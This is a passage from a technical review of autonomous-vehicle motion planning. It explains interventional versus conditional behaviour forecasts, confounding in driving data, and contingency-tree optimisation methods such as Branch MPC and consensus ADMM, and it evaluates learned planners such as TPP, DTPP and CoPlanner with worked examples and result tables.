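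Ordinary accuracy scores would not have revealed the fault. The recorded drivers chose their actions in response to one another, so a conditional forecast fits the recordings better than an interventional one. Giving the original network the robot's plan improved its likelihood score by 13.4 per cent, but the corrected network gained only 4.8 per cent. A benchmark that used this score alone would have ranked the faulty network higher. Their errors in final position were almost the same, at 3.76 and 3.72 metres.

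Tang and colleagues did not test either network in a planner, and the average effects were only a few centimetres. They expect the bias to matter mainly in highly interactive situations, which are a small share of traffic. They call their test a minimum requirement. A network can pass it and still forecast poorly for plans unlike those in the data, so they recommend a separate check for such plans.

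### Step-by-step forecasts and hidden cues

Models that build the future one step at a time can follow the same rule without a special correction. The planner fixes the robot's actions, and the model generates everyone else's next movement from what has happened up to that point. *MotionLM* (Seff, Cera and colleagues, 2023), from Waymo, uses this approach. It updates all road users twice a second over an eight-second forecast, so they can react only after a half-second delay. That delay is realistic because drivers generally need at least that long to lift their foot off the accelerator when a car ahead brakes.

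Seff and colleagues compared this *temporally causal* version with an *acausal* one that also had access to the rest of the robot's trajectory.

| Forecast | Soft mAP (higher is better) | Final position error |
|---|---|---|
| Without the robot's plan | 0.395 | 1.224 m |
| With its past actions only | 0.410 | 1.203 m |
| With its whole trajectory | 0.427 | 1.180 m |

The acausal version was the most accurate, but Seff and colleagues attribute most of its extra accuracy to forecasts that make no sense as reactions. Their example is an autonomous car stopped behind another vehicle. In recordings, the car behind usually moves forward because the one in front has already done so. If the autonomous car plans to drive into the space the front vehicle occupies, the acausal forecast can imply that this vehicle will move away in time, when in reality the autonomous car would hit it from behind.

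At the junction, a step-by-step model also removes the error if the recordings show whether the other car is slowing down. The forecast for the first step does not depend on the robot's plan, so the other car begins to slow in half of the simulated futures and keeps its speed in the rest. When the robot enters, the model can use the other car's speed in its forecast. If that car has not slowed, the model no longer treats the robot's entry as evidence that the car is yielding, and the overall probability of yielding stays near 50 per cent.

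Now suppose that oncoming drivers make eye contact before slowing down to yield, and that the dataset contains only positions and speeds. The turning drivers saw this cue, but it is missing from the model's data, so the two kinds of oncoming driver look the same in the first step. Once the robot has entered, the model's best estimate from the recordings is again a 0.89 probability that the other driver will yield, so using only past actions has delayed the error by one step.

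The missing cue is a *confounder*, meaning that it affects both drivers' actions and so links them. Seff and colleagues state that their method cannot remove this kind of bias, and that observational data cannot in general reveal the effects of interventions. More training data of the same kind would not help, because it would also lack the cue. Recording gaze, gestures or indicators could help if drivers respond to them.

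### What recordings leave out

Several studies from 2026 examine this gap between prediction and intervention. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) gives formal conditions under which a conditional forecast equals an interventional one. Two of them matter most here:

- **Conditional exchangeability**, Y(a) ⊥ A | H: given the recorded history H, the action A that was taken must provide no further information about what would have happened under any action a.
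- **Positivity**, p(a | h) > 0: every action the planner considers must sometimes occur in the data after the same history.

The eye-contact example violates exchangeability, because the turning driver's action provides information about a cue missing from the history. Positivity fails if, for example, no recorded driver edges in ahead of a fast-moving truck. The network will still produce a forecast for that plan, but the recordings contain no evidence about what would follow.

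*AnyGoal* (2026) describes another result of having too few alternative actions in the data. It concerns *world models*, which predict how a scene will change after an action. If the recorded agent nearly always takes the same action in a given situation, a network can fit the data just as well by ignoring the action, and its forecast will then be almost the same for every plan. In traffic, this would produce the opposite of the error described by Tang and colleagues. An active planner would behave like a passive one, because its behaviour model would predict no benefit from edging in.

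Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ReactSim-Bench*, tested how simulated drivers respond when an autonomous car departs from its recorded path. They selected 2,636 nuPlan scenes in which the new path would usually cause a collision if other traffic replayed its recorded movements. With replayed traffic, an average of 0.98 vehicles per scene were at fault in a collision with the car. SMART, the step-by-step model described earlier, reduced this to 0.142, which suggests that its simulated drivers reacted in most cases.

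When SMART controlled the autonomous car as well as the other traffic, the figure was only 0.0125. Poor reactions explain only part of the difference, because the researchers chose the new paths to create conflicts, and a model that controls every vehicle can coordinate them. But another model, CATK, was slightly more realistic than SMART by the usual measures and no better at reacting, with a figure of 0.143. Similarity to recordings is therefore a poor guide to how well a model responds to unusual plans.

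In *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) call the general problem a "prediction-intervention mismatch". They argue that claims about the effects of actions nobody took need explicit causal assumptions, supported where possible by controlled experiments, natural experiments or interactive simulation.

Resani and Shi (2026), in *Do-JEPA*, save a simulator's complete state, run it once with an action and once with a reference action, usually doing nothing, and train a world model to predict the difference. Everything else is identical in the two runs, so the difference is the effect of the action. On natural sequences of actions, this model's error in predicting physical effects was 13.5 per cent lower than that of a model trained on the same pairs of runs as separate examples. Training on the differences made ordinary forecasts less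 accurate when they trained a model from scratch, but not when they fine-tuned an existing one.

These experiments involved objects that a robot moves, not people. Engineers could apply the same method to simulated traffic, but the model would learn how the simulated drivers respond. If those drivers' behaviour was based on biased recordings, the pairs would reproduce the bias.

### Overconfidence in closed-loop tests

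A forecast that responds to the robot in the right order can still lead to reckless driving if the planner discards some of the possible responses. Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* that planners whose forecasts depend on the robot's plan often assume that the robot acts and others give way. They compared five planners in nuPlan, all using SMART as the behaviour model. *INTERACT* (2026) also adapts SMART to depend on the robot's plan, without retraining it.

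Each planner attempted 20 merges from a slip road, with simulated drivers who ranged from cooperative to uncooperative.

| Forecast used by the planner | Collisions | Mean time to merge |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the robot's plan | 10% | 11.5 s |
| Depends only on the previously chosen plan | 25% | 7.8 s |
| Depends on each candidate plan, most likely response only | 20% | 7.5 s |
| Depends on each candidate plan, fixed probabilities for responses | 15% | 9.1 s |
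| Depends on each candidate plan, probabilities change over the horizon | 0% | 8.3 s |

The planner that ignored the robot's influence was the slowest. Three of the four planners that accounted for it merged faster but collided more often. Mustafa and colleagues attribute these collisions to forecasts that overestimated other drivers' willingness to yield. Their own planner, in the last row, kept several possible responses to each plan and updated their probabilities as the simulated interaction went on. It avoided collisions and merged almost as quickly as the fastest planners.

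The collision rates correspond to two, five, four, three and zero collisions in 20 runs each, so the ranking is uncertain. The simulated drivers also followed a hand-written rule, so the experiment does not show whether SMART predicts real drivers' responses correctly. Still, the behaviour model was the same in every row, so the differences came from how the planners used it.

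## How is a contingency plan written as a tree and solved in time?

The planner has to combine the behaviour model's predicted futures into one plan before the next planning round, often within a tenth of a second. Planners that build an explicit tree usually do this by numerical optimisation. They assign one trajectory to each future, require all the trajectories to begin with the same actions, and search for the set with the lowest expected cost.

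### The optimisation problem

Phiquepal and Toussaint (2026), in *Optimizing Trajectory-Trees in Belief Space*, give a compact version for a tree that splits once:

minimise Σ_m p(m) Σ_t c_m(x_m(t), u_m(t))

subject to the following conditions in every future m:

- x_m(t+1) = f(x_m(t), u_m(t)) at every step t
- g_m(x_m(t), u_m(t)) ≤ 0 at every step t
- u_m(t) = ũ(t) at every step t < L

The symbols have these meanings:

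- **p(m)** is the probability of future m according to the behaviour model.
- **x_m(t)** is the robot's state at step t in that future, such as its position and speed, and **u_m(t)** is its control, such as acceleration and steering.
- **c_m** is the cost of one step, for example for delay or harsh braking.
- **f** is a model of the robot's physics, which gives the next state.
- **g_m** expresses the limits that apply in that future, such as a minimum distance to another car. It is positive when the robot breaks a limit.
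- **ũ(t)** is the shared control at step t, and **L** is the number of steps in the trunk.

Suppose the plan for the left turn covers 20 steps of a quarter of a second each, with a trunk of 4 steps. Drawn on a map, the plan is a single line from the robot to the edge of the junction, where it forks. One branch of 16 steps continues through the turn, for the future in which the driver yields, and the other brakes to a stop.

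The last condition is the *non-anticipativity* constraint, which requires the robot to take the same actions in futures it cannot yet tell apart. Without it, the problem would split into two separate problems, each solved as if the robot already knew what the driver would do. In the earlier cost example, solving them separately gives a mean of 5.8, which the robot cannot attain. If the constraint applies until the end of the plan, only fixed plans remain, and the best of them has a cost of 10. If it applies only until the robot has edged in and seen the driver's response, the cost is 6.8.

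Trees with several splits need a more general constraint, which Zheng and colleagues write as u_b(t) = u_b′(t) for all t < τ(b, b′), where τ(b, b′) is the first step at which the robot has enough information to tell branch b from branch b′. If one driver's intention becomes clear after one second and another's after two, the trunk splits at one second and each branch splits again at two. Many planners fix these branching times in advance.

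The probabilities affect the costs but not the limits. Suppose the best first acceleration is +1 m/s² if the driver yields, with probability 0.6, and −1 m/s² if not, and the cost in each future is the squared difference from that value. The best shared acceleration is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2 m/s². But if the robot can stop in time only when its first acceleration is zero or less, the best allowed value is 0, even if the driver yields 99 per cent of the time. Phiquepal and Toussaint enforce the limits in this way, however unlikely a future is. Other planners allow a small probability of breaking a limit or add a penalty for it, so their designers must decide how much weight to give an unlikely but dangerous future.

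### Hardy and Campbell's planner and Branch MPC

Hardy and Campbell used a probabilistic limit. Their planner described its contingency paths as splines, which are smooth curves defined by a few numbers, so the optimiser had fewer values to adjust than if it had chosen a separate control at every step.

Their planner needed its quick bound on the collision probability because an optimiser has to check that probability many times along every path. The bound was accurate enough for the robot to pass a vehicle in the next lane, whereas a very loose bound would have made ordinary driving look dangerous.

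That planner was passive, meaning that it did not model the robot's influence on others. Chen, Rosolia and colleagues (2021) included this influence in *Interactive multi-modal motion planning with Branch Model Predictive Control*. Their method, Branch MPC, starts with a short list of policies for the other agent, such as "keep the same speed", "slow down" and "change lane". It simulates each policy for a fixed number of steps, then lets the other agent choose again. This produces a scenario tree of the other agent's possible movements, and the planner computes a tree of robot trajectories with the same shape.

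Each policy depends only on the other agent's own state, so the robot's plan changes the probability of a branch but not the other agent's path within it. A hand-written formula assigns a lower probability to policies that would bring the other agent close to a collision with the robot's planned trajectory. The planner therefore minimises Σ_i w_i(x) J_i, where J_i is the cost of branch i and the weight w_i(x) depends on the robot's planned states x.

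This product is hard to minimise directly, so Chen and colleagues use sequential quadratic programming. The solver replaces the problem with a simpler approximation around the previous solution, solves that, and repeats this in the next planning round. One part of the approximation is for reducing the cost of each branch, and the other is for making high-cost branches less likely. Suppose the branch in which the other car changes lane costs 100 and the alternatives cost 10. If moving forward a metre lowers the probability of the lane change by 0.05, the expected cost falls by 0.05 × 90 = 4.5, which may be worth the extra effort.

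The simulated robot car behaved this way when it tried to overtake. It first nudged forward, which made the other car less likely to move into its lane. After about 2.5 seconds, the estimated probability of that move was very low, and the robot overtook. A planner that looked for one trajectory safe against every possible movement stayed stuck behind the other car. In a merging test, the robot prepared to go either ahead of or behind the other car and eventually let it pass.

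Chen and colleagues also tested the method on a real four-legged robot that had to cross the path of another robot. A person steered the other robot by remote control. The first robot prepared to cross in front if the other stopped, and to wait or sidestep if the other kept walking. The solver became unstable because its solution changed too much between rounds, so the researchers had to add a penalty for large changes. They warn that the solver can still settle on a poor plan when a better one exists.

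These tests demonstrate the method but don't measure safety. In simulation, the other car chose its policy using the same formula as the planner, so the behaviour model was correct by design. Each test also had only one other agent.

The same kind of tree can include or ignore the robot's influence on the other driver. *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a non-reactive version, in which the other driver continues much as before with random variation, and a reactive version, in which a behaviour model predicts how the driver responds to the robot.

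### How fast the tree grows

With several agents, the planner has to consider combinations of their choices. Three modes for each of five agents give 3⁵ = 243 joint futures. If every agent can choose again at a second and a third split, there are 243³, or about 14 million, joint futures. The next table shows how many control steps a planner would have to optimise for a plan of 25 time steps.

| Tree | Branches | Control steps |
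|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | 1 | 25 |
| One agent, one split after step 5 | 3 | 65 |
| Five agents, one split after step 5 | 243 | 4,865 |
| Five agents, splits after steps 5, 10 and 15 | 14,348,907 | about 144 million |

The third row, for example, is 5 + 243 × 20. The trunk adds only five steps however many branches there are, so nearly all the computation is in the branches.

With a joint forecast of six futures, the planner needs only six branches, but the actual future often matches none of them, as Parallel ModeSeq's miss rate shows.

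### Making the tree smaller

Splitting the tree only once or twice avoids its fastest growth. Phiquepal and Toussaint split once, as does *Motion Planning under Uncertainty* (2024), which feeds a learned forecaster's modes to Branch MPC. Splitting once assumes that all uncertainty disappears at the same moment. Phiquepal and Toussaint's planner is also passive. They point out that it cannot plan an action in order to learn something, because the information arrives at the split whatever the robot does.

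Another remedy is to merge futures that require similar plans. In *Clustering obstacle predictions to improve contingency planning for autonomous road vehicles*, Hardy and Campbell (2011) grouped forecasts by their potential effect on the robot's path. In simulation, this kept many of the benefits of contingency planning with fewer paths. However, a merged branch has to suit every future in its group.

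Some futures can be merged without loss. In Phiquepal and Toussaint's main driving example, a car approaches several pedestrians who may cross the road. Four pedestrians give 2⁴ = 16 combinations, but the plan depends only on which crossing pedestrian is nearest, because the car will have to stop there anyway. This leaves five futures, one for each pedestrian being the nearest to cross and one for a clear road. If three pedestrians each cross with probability 0.15, for example, the road is clear with probability 0.85³, or about 0.61.

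The researchers also tried smaller trees in 30-minute simulations of a street with 80 pedestrians per kilometre, 1 per cent of whom crossed. The cost combines acceleration with deviation from the desired speed.

| Plan | Mean cost | Mean speed | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan, stops for every uncertain pedestrian | 93.5 | 5.0 m/s | 4 ms |
| 2 branches | 53.2 | 8.2 m/s | 10 ms |
| 3 branches | 48.4 | 8.5 m/s | 14 ms |
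| 4 branches | 47.5 | 8.6 m/s | 16 ms |
| 5 branches | 46.5 | 8.6 m/s | 20 ms |
| Intentions known in advance | 18.7 | 12.4 m/s | 1 ms |

The second branch accounted for about 86 per cent of the improvement from the fixed plan to the five-branch tree. When 25 per cent of pedestrians crossed, five branches lowered the cost only from 127.6 to 115.7, because the car usually had to stop anyway. Knowing everyone's intentions lowered it only slightly further, to 115.2.

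Planners can also leave out some agents. *CogDrive* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes only the nearest neighbours when classifying interactions. This is simple, but a fast vehicle further away may matter more than a slow one nearby. Planners could use Tolstaya and colleagues' interactivity score instead of distance.

A safer test uses *reachable sets*, which contain every position a vehicle could reach within a given time. If a vehicle's reachable set does not overlap the robot's, the two cannot collide in that time, so the planner can safely ignore the vehicle. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving*, use this test to decide which vehicles to ignore. *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (2025) uses reachability to choose which predicted modes enter the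 tree. The test depends on correct assumptions about how vehicles can move, and in dense traffic it may rule out very few vehicles.

Dropping unlikely modes is riskier. Zheng and colleagues warn in their review that pruning can remove safety-critical scenarios. A planner should merge near-copies of a path before it drops unlikely ones. Otherwise, it may discard a likely manoeuvre because the forecaster has split its probability among several similar paths.

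Some planners keep just two branches however many vehicles there are. In *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), the normal branch avoids the other vehicles' predicted positions, while the emergency branch avoids their reachable sets. Each additional vehicle adds constraints to the two trajectories but no new branch. The drawback is that the robot has one fallback for all behaviours instead of a separate response to each.

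### Using the structure of the tree

A solver can also do less work on the same tree by using the fact that each state is directly connected only to the one before it and those immediately after it. Many general optimisation methods repeatedly solve a large set of linear equations. If the solver treats every variable as connected to every other, the work grows with the cube of the number of variables. Going from 65 control steps to 4,865, a factor of 75, would take about 420,000 times as much work.

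*Riccati recursion*, a standard method in control, uses this fact for problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. It starts at the end of the plan and works backwards, computing the lowest remaining cost V from each possible state:

V_t(x) = min_u [c(x, u) + V_t+1(f(x, u))]

For these problems V is a quadratic function, so the solver only has to store a few coefficients at each step. The branches are independent, so the solver can process them in parallel. Where they meet, it weights each branch's function by its probability and adds them, V(x) = Σ_m p(m) V_m(x), then continues back along the trunk. Each trunk control applies to all the futures after it, which satisfies non-anticipativity automatically.

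The work now grows in proportion to the number of steps, so the larger tree takes about 75 times as long to solve, instead of 420,000 times. Collision limits and curved motion require several such passes, each on a new approximation of the problem. According to Zheng and colleagues' review, solvers built for ordinary fixed plans may need special routines to take full advantage of a tree. General-purpose solvers such as IPOPT can also recover part of the saving by skipping connections that do not exist. None of these methods reduces the number of branches, so a tree with 14 million of them is still too large to solve in time.

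### Parallel branches that agree on the trunk

The *alternating direction method of multipliers*, or ADMM, divides the tree into one problem per future. Each problem gets its own copy of the trunk, and the solver gradually brings the copies into agreement. This version is called consensus ADMM. To the cost of each future, the solver adds two terms for disagreement:

p(m) c_m(u_m) + η_m (u_m − ũ) + (ρ/2)(u_m − ũ)²

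Here u_m is that future's copy of the trunk controls and ũ is the current shared version. The number ρ sets the strength of the penalty, and η_m works like a price on disagreement. Each round has three steps:

1. Every future's problem finds its best trajectory, in parallel with the others.
2. The solver averages the copies of the trunk to obtain a new ũ.
3. It adds ρ(u_m − ũ) to each price η_m, so that a copy that stays too high or too low pays more for it in the next round.

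The two-future acceleration example shows the process, starting from ũ = 0 with ρ = 1 and prices of zero.

| Round | Copy for "yields" | Copy for "does not yield" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | −0.44 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.34 | −0.14 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.18 |

Both copies approach the correct value of 0.2 m/s². The average is unweighted, but the probabilities still affect the result because each future's cost includes them.

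Phiquepal and Toussaint's solver handles collision limits in the same rounds, so it doesn't have to satisfy them fully before each comparison of the trunks. It usually needs 10 to 30 rounds, and its running time grows almost in proportion to the number of branches. In a second test, a car steered around obstacles that might have been false detections. Two uncertain obstacles gave four branches, and solving the tree in parts was 2.75 times as fast as solving it in one piece.

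Their proof that the method finds the best plan covers only convex problems with equality constraints. In a convex problem, the average of two acceptable plans is also acceptable. Driving around an obstacle is not convex, because averaging a path on the left with one on the right can give a path through the obstacle. Later rounds may correct this, but they are not guaranteed to. A poor choice of ρ can also mean more rounds or a worse plan, as Zheng and colleagues warn in their review.

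*Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (Lechardoy, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) applies consensus ADMM to a harder problem, the *contingency game*, in which the other agents also optimise their own trajectories. The solver therefore has to find mutually compatible choices for everyone in every future. The tree splits several times. For example, with two people who each have two possible intentions, all four futures share the first part of the trunk. Once the first person's intention is clear, the futures separate into two pairs, and the solver requires agreement only within each pair.

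This planner got the robot past two people safely and in time in 94 of 100 simulated encounters. A planner with the same four futures but a single split succeeded in 66. The planner with more splits was also faster, averaging 0.46 seconds per plan against 1.72 for the single split. However, 0.46 seconds is still too slow to replan at every 0.2-second step of the simulation.

Some of the failures came from the solver, which Lechardoy and colleagues limited to eight rounds. In difficult cases, this was too few for the copies to agree, which led to safety violations despite the constraints. In other cases, the robot slowed down too much and could not get past.

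The table compares running times from the two 2026 papers.

| Planner and task | Uncertain agents or obstacles | Branches | Time per plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phiquepal and Toussaint, pedestrians | Up to 4 | 5 | 20–21 ms |
| Phiquepal and Toussaint, obstacles | 2 | 4 | 37–49 ms |
| Lechardoy and colleagues, two people | 2 | 4 | 460 ms (mean) |
| Lechardoy and colleagues, motorway overtaking | 4 | 16 | 2,140 ms (median) |

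The number of branches explains only part of the difference in speed. The pedestrian planner is fast partly because it controls only acceleration along a fixed route, while Lechardoy and colleagues' solver also computes the other agents' plans. The planners also ran on different computers. In 2021, Chen and colleagues' Branch MPC took up to 100 milliseconds to plan around one other car, with two successive splits and nine complete futures.

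In their review, Zheng and colleagues report that recent consensus ADMM planners run in tens of milliseconds in dense traffic with hidden vehicles. Zheng, Yang and colleagues' planner is of this type and has only two branches, one that explores and one that falls back to safety. They tested it in simulation and on a one-tenth-scale car.

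## How do planners search the branches when a learned model supplies the reactions?

Most of the tree solvers described so far receive their forecasts before the search begins. Branch MPC is an exception, because it uses a short formula to calculate how the robot's plan changes each branch's probability. A neural network that predicts reactions takes far longer to evaluate than this formula, and each candidate plan needs its own forecast, so a planner that compares hundreds of plans several times a second cannot run a large network separately for each one.

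Researchers have tried several ways around this problem. *Tree-structured Policy Planning with Learned Behavior Models* (Chen, Karkus and colleagues, 2023) restricts the robot to a small tree of trajectories and forecasts several responses to each. *DTPP* (Huang, Karkus and colleagues, 2023) forecasts one response to each of up to 30 plans in a single pass through a network. *CoPlanner* (Zhong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) generates the movements of the robot and the other road users together. *INTERACT* (September 2026) makes one forecast for each of five driving intents, such as an early lane change, and reuses it for similar plans.

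Of the four, only Tree Policy Planning returns a true contingency plan.

| Planner | Forecasts for each candidate plan | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Tree Policy Planning | Several responses, which branch again at a second stage | A contingency plan |
| DTPP | One response | One trajectory |
| CoPlanner | Three futures with the same first four seconds | One trajectory, chosen by its mean score across the futures |
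| INTERACT | One response, shared by all plans with the same intent | One trajectory |

All four replan continually, so the robot can switch to a different trajectory later. But DTPP, CoPlanner and INTERACT do not account for this when they compare first moves, which is the same weakness the fixed planner had at the junction.

### Tree Policy Planning

Tree Policy Planning (TPP), from NVIDIA and Stanford, has the same lead author as Branch MPC. It chooses from a finite set of trajectories rather than a continuous range of controls. The planner picks target states a few seconds ahead, some from fixed combinations of acceleration and steering and others along nearby lanes. It connects the car's current state to each target with a smooth curve and discards curves the car could not follow. It then repeats this from the end of each remaining curve to build a tree of trajectories for the car.

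For each complete path through this tree, the behaviour model produces a scenario tree of possible responses. In the tests, both trees had two stages, and each node of the scenario tree split into four joint futures.

The planner combines the trees by dynamic programming, working backwards from the last stage:

V(r, e) = L(r, e) + min_r′ Σ_e′ P(e′) V(r′, e′)

Here r is the robot's current trajectory segment, e is the response of the other road users during that segment, and L is the cost of the two together. The robot can choose any segment r′ that continues from r, and e′ is a possible response to r′. V is the lowest expected cost from this point on. The formula assumes that by the end of each stage the robot knows which response has occurred.

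In the left-turn example, edging in costs 1. If the driver yields, which has probability 0.6, the robot can then turn at a cost of 3 or wait at a cost of 10. If the driver doesn't yield, turning costs 100 and waiting still costs 10. TPP finds the best continuation for each response and then averages their costs, which gives 1 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 10 = 6.8. A planner that returns one trajectory averages the cost of each continuation over the responses and then picks the lowest, which is waiting, for a total of 1 + 10 = 11. Both planners use the same forecasts and costs, so the difference comes from whether they average before or after choosing a continuation.

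### Causal consistency

Dynamic programming works only if the forecasts for different robot trajectories match for as long as the trajectories are the same. Suppose two plans both begin by edging in, then one turns and the other stops. A network that takes each whole plan as input might forecast that the oncoming driver slows down during the edging in for the plan that turns, but not for the plan that stops. The robot's later choice would then appear to change what the driver had already done.

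Chen and colleagues exclude this with a condition they call *causal consistency*. If two robot trajectories are identical up to the end of a stage, their forecasts must be identical up to that point too. After edging in, the robot therefore faces the same set of possible responses whichever continuation it chooses. Tang and colleagues applied the same rule to interventional forecasts, but between individual time steps rather than stages.

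A behaviour model meets the condition if it generates its forecast one stage at a time and always gives the same output for the same input. If it draws random samples, it must use the same random numbers for all plans that share a beginning. Chen and colleagues prove that the method finds the best policy within the two trees if the forecasts are consistent.

The forecasts can still be wrong even when the condition holds. Within a stage, the network still receives the robot's whole segment as input, so a movement at the end of the segment may affect the forecast for its beginning. Hidden cues, such as eye contact, can also still cause errors.

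Recordings do not show how people would have responded to a different plan, so Chen and colleagues trained the network by adding random changes to the recorded robot's trajectory and keeping everyone else's recorded movements as the correct answer. They also penalised forecasts in which another vehicle collided with the changed trajectory. This penalty teaches the network to predict that other drivers will get out of the robot's way, which is a risky assumption when a plan depends on it.

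### How well TPP drove

Chen and colleagues tested TPP in 100 city scenes from nuScenes, using a simulator called BITS in which learned models control the other cars. They added extra vehicles around the robot to create more interactions. They compared TPP with two planners that used the same candidate trajectories and forecasts but each returned a single trajectory. One considered all the predicted futures, and the other considered only the most likely one. The table gives the percentage of time steps in which the robot was in a collision.

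| Behaviour model | TPP | One trajectory, all futures | One trajectory, most likely future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-based network | 0.46% | 0.80% | 1.23% |
| PredictionNet | 1.02% | 1.34% | 1.60% |
| AgentFormer | 0.97% | 1.08% | 2.52% |
| AgentFormer with random sampling | 3.92% | 1.40% | 1.04% |

TPP had the lowest rate with three of the four models. In the last row, where the network drew new random samples in every planning round, TPP did far worse than the other planners. The forecasts were about as accurate as before, and Chen and colleagues suspect that the problem was inconsistency between rounds. A contingency planner is especially sensitive to this because it may choose its first move to prepare for a branch that is missing from the next forecast.

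The image-based network had the largest forecasting errors of the first three, yet it produced the fewest collisions. But a very crude forecast was harmful. With a hand-written model in which other cars either kept their speed or braked, TPP had a collision rate of 1.75 per cent, higher than five of the six single-trajectory results in the first three rows.

When the forecasts no longer depended on the robot's plan, collision rates rose from 0.46 to 0.53 per cent with the image-based network and from 0.97 to 1.30 per cent with AgentFormer, but fell from 1.00 to 0.63 per cent with PredictionNet. Forecasts that did depend on the plan let the robot cover more ground with all three networks, especially PredictionNet. This pattern would fit PredictionNet overestimating how readily others give way, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

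Conditioning was also slow. Forecasting for every robot trajectory took 150 milliseconds with the image-based network (compared with 37 milliseconds for a single unconditional forecast), 2.6 seconds with AgentFormer (compared with 150 milliseconds) and 5 seconds with PredictionNet (compared with 75 milliseconds). The dynamic programming took only 11 milliseconds, so the forecasts were clearly the bottleneck, although the code was not optimised.

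### DTPP: thirty forecasts in one pass

DTPP reduces this computation by processing the scene separately from the robot's plans. One part of the network, the encoder, processes the road layout and the last two seconds of movement. Its output does not depend on what the robot will do, so it needs to run only once per planning round. A second part, the decoder, takes up to 30 candidate plans together and forecasts a response to each.

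A mask in the decoder stops information from passing between plans. It also stops the robot's movements after time t from affecting the forecast up to t. This is stricter than TPP's rule, which applies to whole stages.

The search has two stages. The planner first generates up to 30 trajectories for the first three seconds, forecasts the responses and keeps the five with the lowest costs. It then extends each of these to eight seconds in six ways, which again makes 30 plans. A full round took 98 milliseconds, compared with 599 milliseconds for a more conventional network that had to process the scene again for every plan.

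DTPP also learns the cost function. The cost of a plan is a weighted sum of ten quantities, averaged over time. Four describe the robot's own motion, such as speed and jerk, and one is a hand-written penalty for being close to other vehicles. The other five are learned measures of interaction. The network sets the weights for each scene.

To train this function, Huang and colleagues turn the costs c of the candidate plans into probabilities:

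P(plan m) = e^(−c_m) / Σ_n e^(−c_n)

For example, if two plans have costs of 1 and 2, their probabilities are about 0.73 and 0.27. Training raises the probability of the plan closest to what the human driver did. This is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's preferences from their behaviour.

The forecasting and cost networks train together. Only the forecast for the candidate plan closest to the recorded drive can be compared with what other drivers did. The forecasts for the other plans affect training through the cost function, so the forecasting network may learn to predict reactions that make those plans look bad, whether or not people would react that way. In one comparison, removing the learned interaction measures made the forecasts more accurate but lowered the driving score in reactive traffic from 89.8 to 79.7.

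### Why DTPP's tree is not a contingency plan

DTPP predicts only one response to each plan, so its tree branches over the robot's choices but not over other drivers' responses. At the junction, it might forecast that the oncoming driver will yield if the robot edges in. It would then plan to turn, with no branch for the 40 per cent of cases in which the driver keeps going. Huang and colleagues suggest predicting several possible responses, with probabilities, as future work.

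DTPP was tested in 200 nuPlan scenarios, 20 from each of ten types that involve movement. In reactive traffic, it scored 89.8, compared with 77.0 for TPP and 91.5 for PDM-Closed. DTPP collided in 5 scenarios (2.5 per cent), TPP in 13 (6.5 per cent) and PDM-Closed in 3 (1.5 per cent).

The researchers gave TPP the same forecasting network as DTPP, so their version of TPP also had only one response per plan. The main difference was the learned cost function, so comparing the two is not a fair test of a single trajectory against a contingency plan. Adding learned costs but training the two networks separately raised the score from 77.0 to 81.1, and joint training raised it to 89.3. Discarding weak plans early then halved the running time and barely changed the score. Without learned costs, early discarding reduced TPP's score to 32.3 because the planner discarded the wrong plans.

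Huang and colleagues also report that planning in two stages scored 89.8, compared with 75.6 for a single eight-second stage. A two-stage plan allows more varied manoeuvres, such as slowing down for three seconds and then speeding up. The higher score cannot come from preparing for different responses, because DTPP doesn't do that.

Later tests gave much lower scores. *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) tested the published version of DTPP on Val14, a general set of 1,090 nuPlan scenarios. DTPP scored 64 when a simple car-following rule controlled the other vehicles, and 62 when SMART did. Val14 includes scenario types that DTPP's original test left out, but this may not fully explain the lower scores.

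Hagedorn and colleagues also tested lane changes in ten scenarios with dense traffic. DTPP scored 73 with rule-based traffic and 24 with SMART. PDM-Closed, which cannot change lanes, fell only from 62 to 46. They note that the dense SMART traffic often left no safe gap, and that planners that declined to change lanes failed less severely. A planner with one forecast per plan is poorly prepared for this, because if that forecast shows a gap staying open, the planner does not account for the chance that it closes.

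### CoPlanner: a shared start and several continuations

CoPlanner does not forecast responses to plans that it has already written down. It uses diffusion models to generate complete futures, each with a path for the robot and for the ten nearest road users. Each planning round has four steps:

1. A diffusion model generates three possible versions of the next four seconds.
2. The planner scores these starts for safety, traffic rules, comfort and progress, and discards any that score zero. If none is left, the robot brakes hard.
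3. A second diffusion model extends each remaining start to eight seconds in three different ways.
4. The planner takes the robot's path from each of these futures and scores it in all three futures that have the same start. It chooses the path with the highest mean score.

The third step adds new continuations while keeping the chosen start fixed. After each round of noise removal, the model overwrites the first four seconds with that start, plus the amount of noise appropriate to that round. The later part then develops to fit the start.

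CoPlanner builds a trunk with three branches, as a contingency planner would, but it uses the branches to compare complete trajectories and then returns one of them. Suppose two paths share the same start. The fast one scores 95 in two futures and 0 in the third, where it causes a collision, while the cautious one scores 70 in all three. CoPlanner picks the cautious path because its mean is 70, compared with 63 for the fast path. A contingency plan would use the fast path in the two futures where it is safe and the cautious path in the third, for a mean of 87. CoPlanner therefore undervalues starts that keep useful options open.

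Its choice of start has the opposite fault. Each start includes the other road users' movements, so choosing a start means choosing how everyone behaves for four seconds. If the oncoming driver yields in one start and keeps going in another, the planner can pick the one in which the driver yields. This is the joint-choice mistake from the left-turn example, although frequent replanning limits how long the robot acts on it.

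The fourth step has a similar mismatch. The planner scores a robot path from one future against the traffic in the other two, but that traffic was responding to a different robot path.

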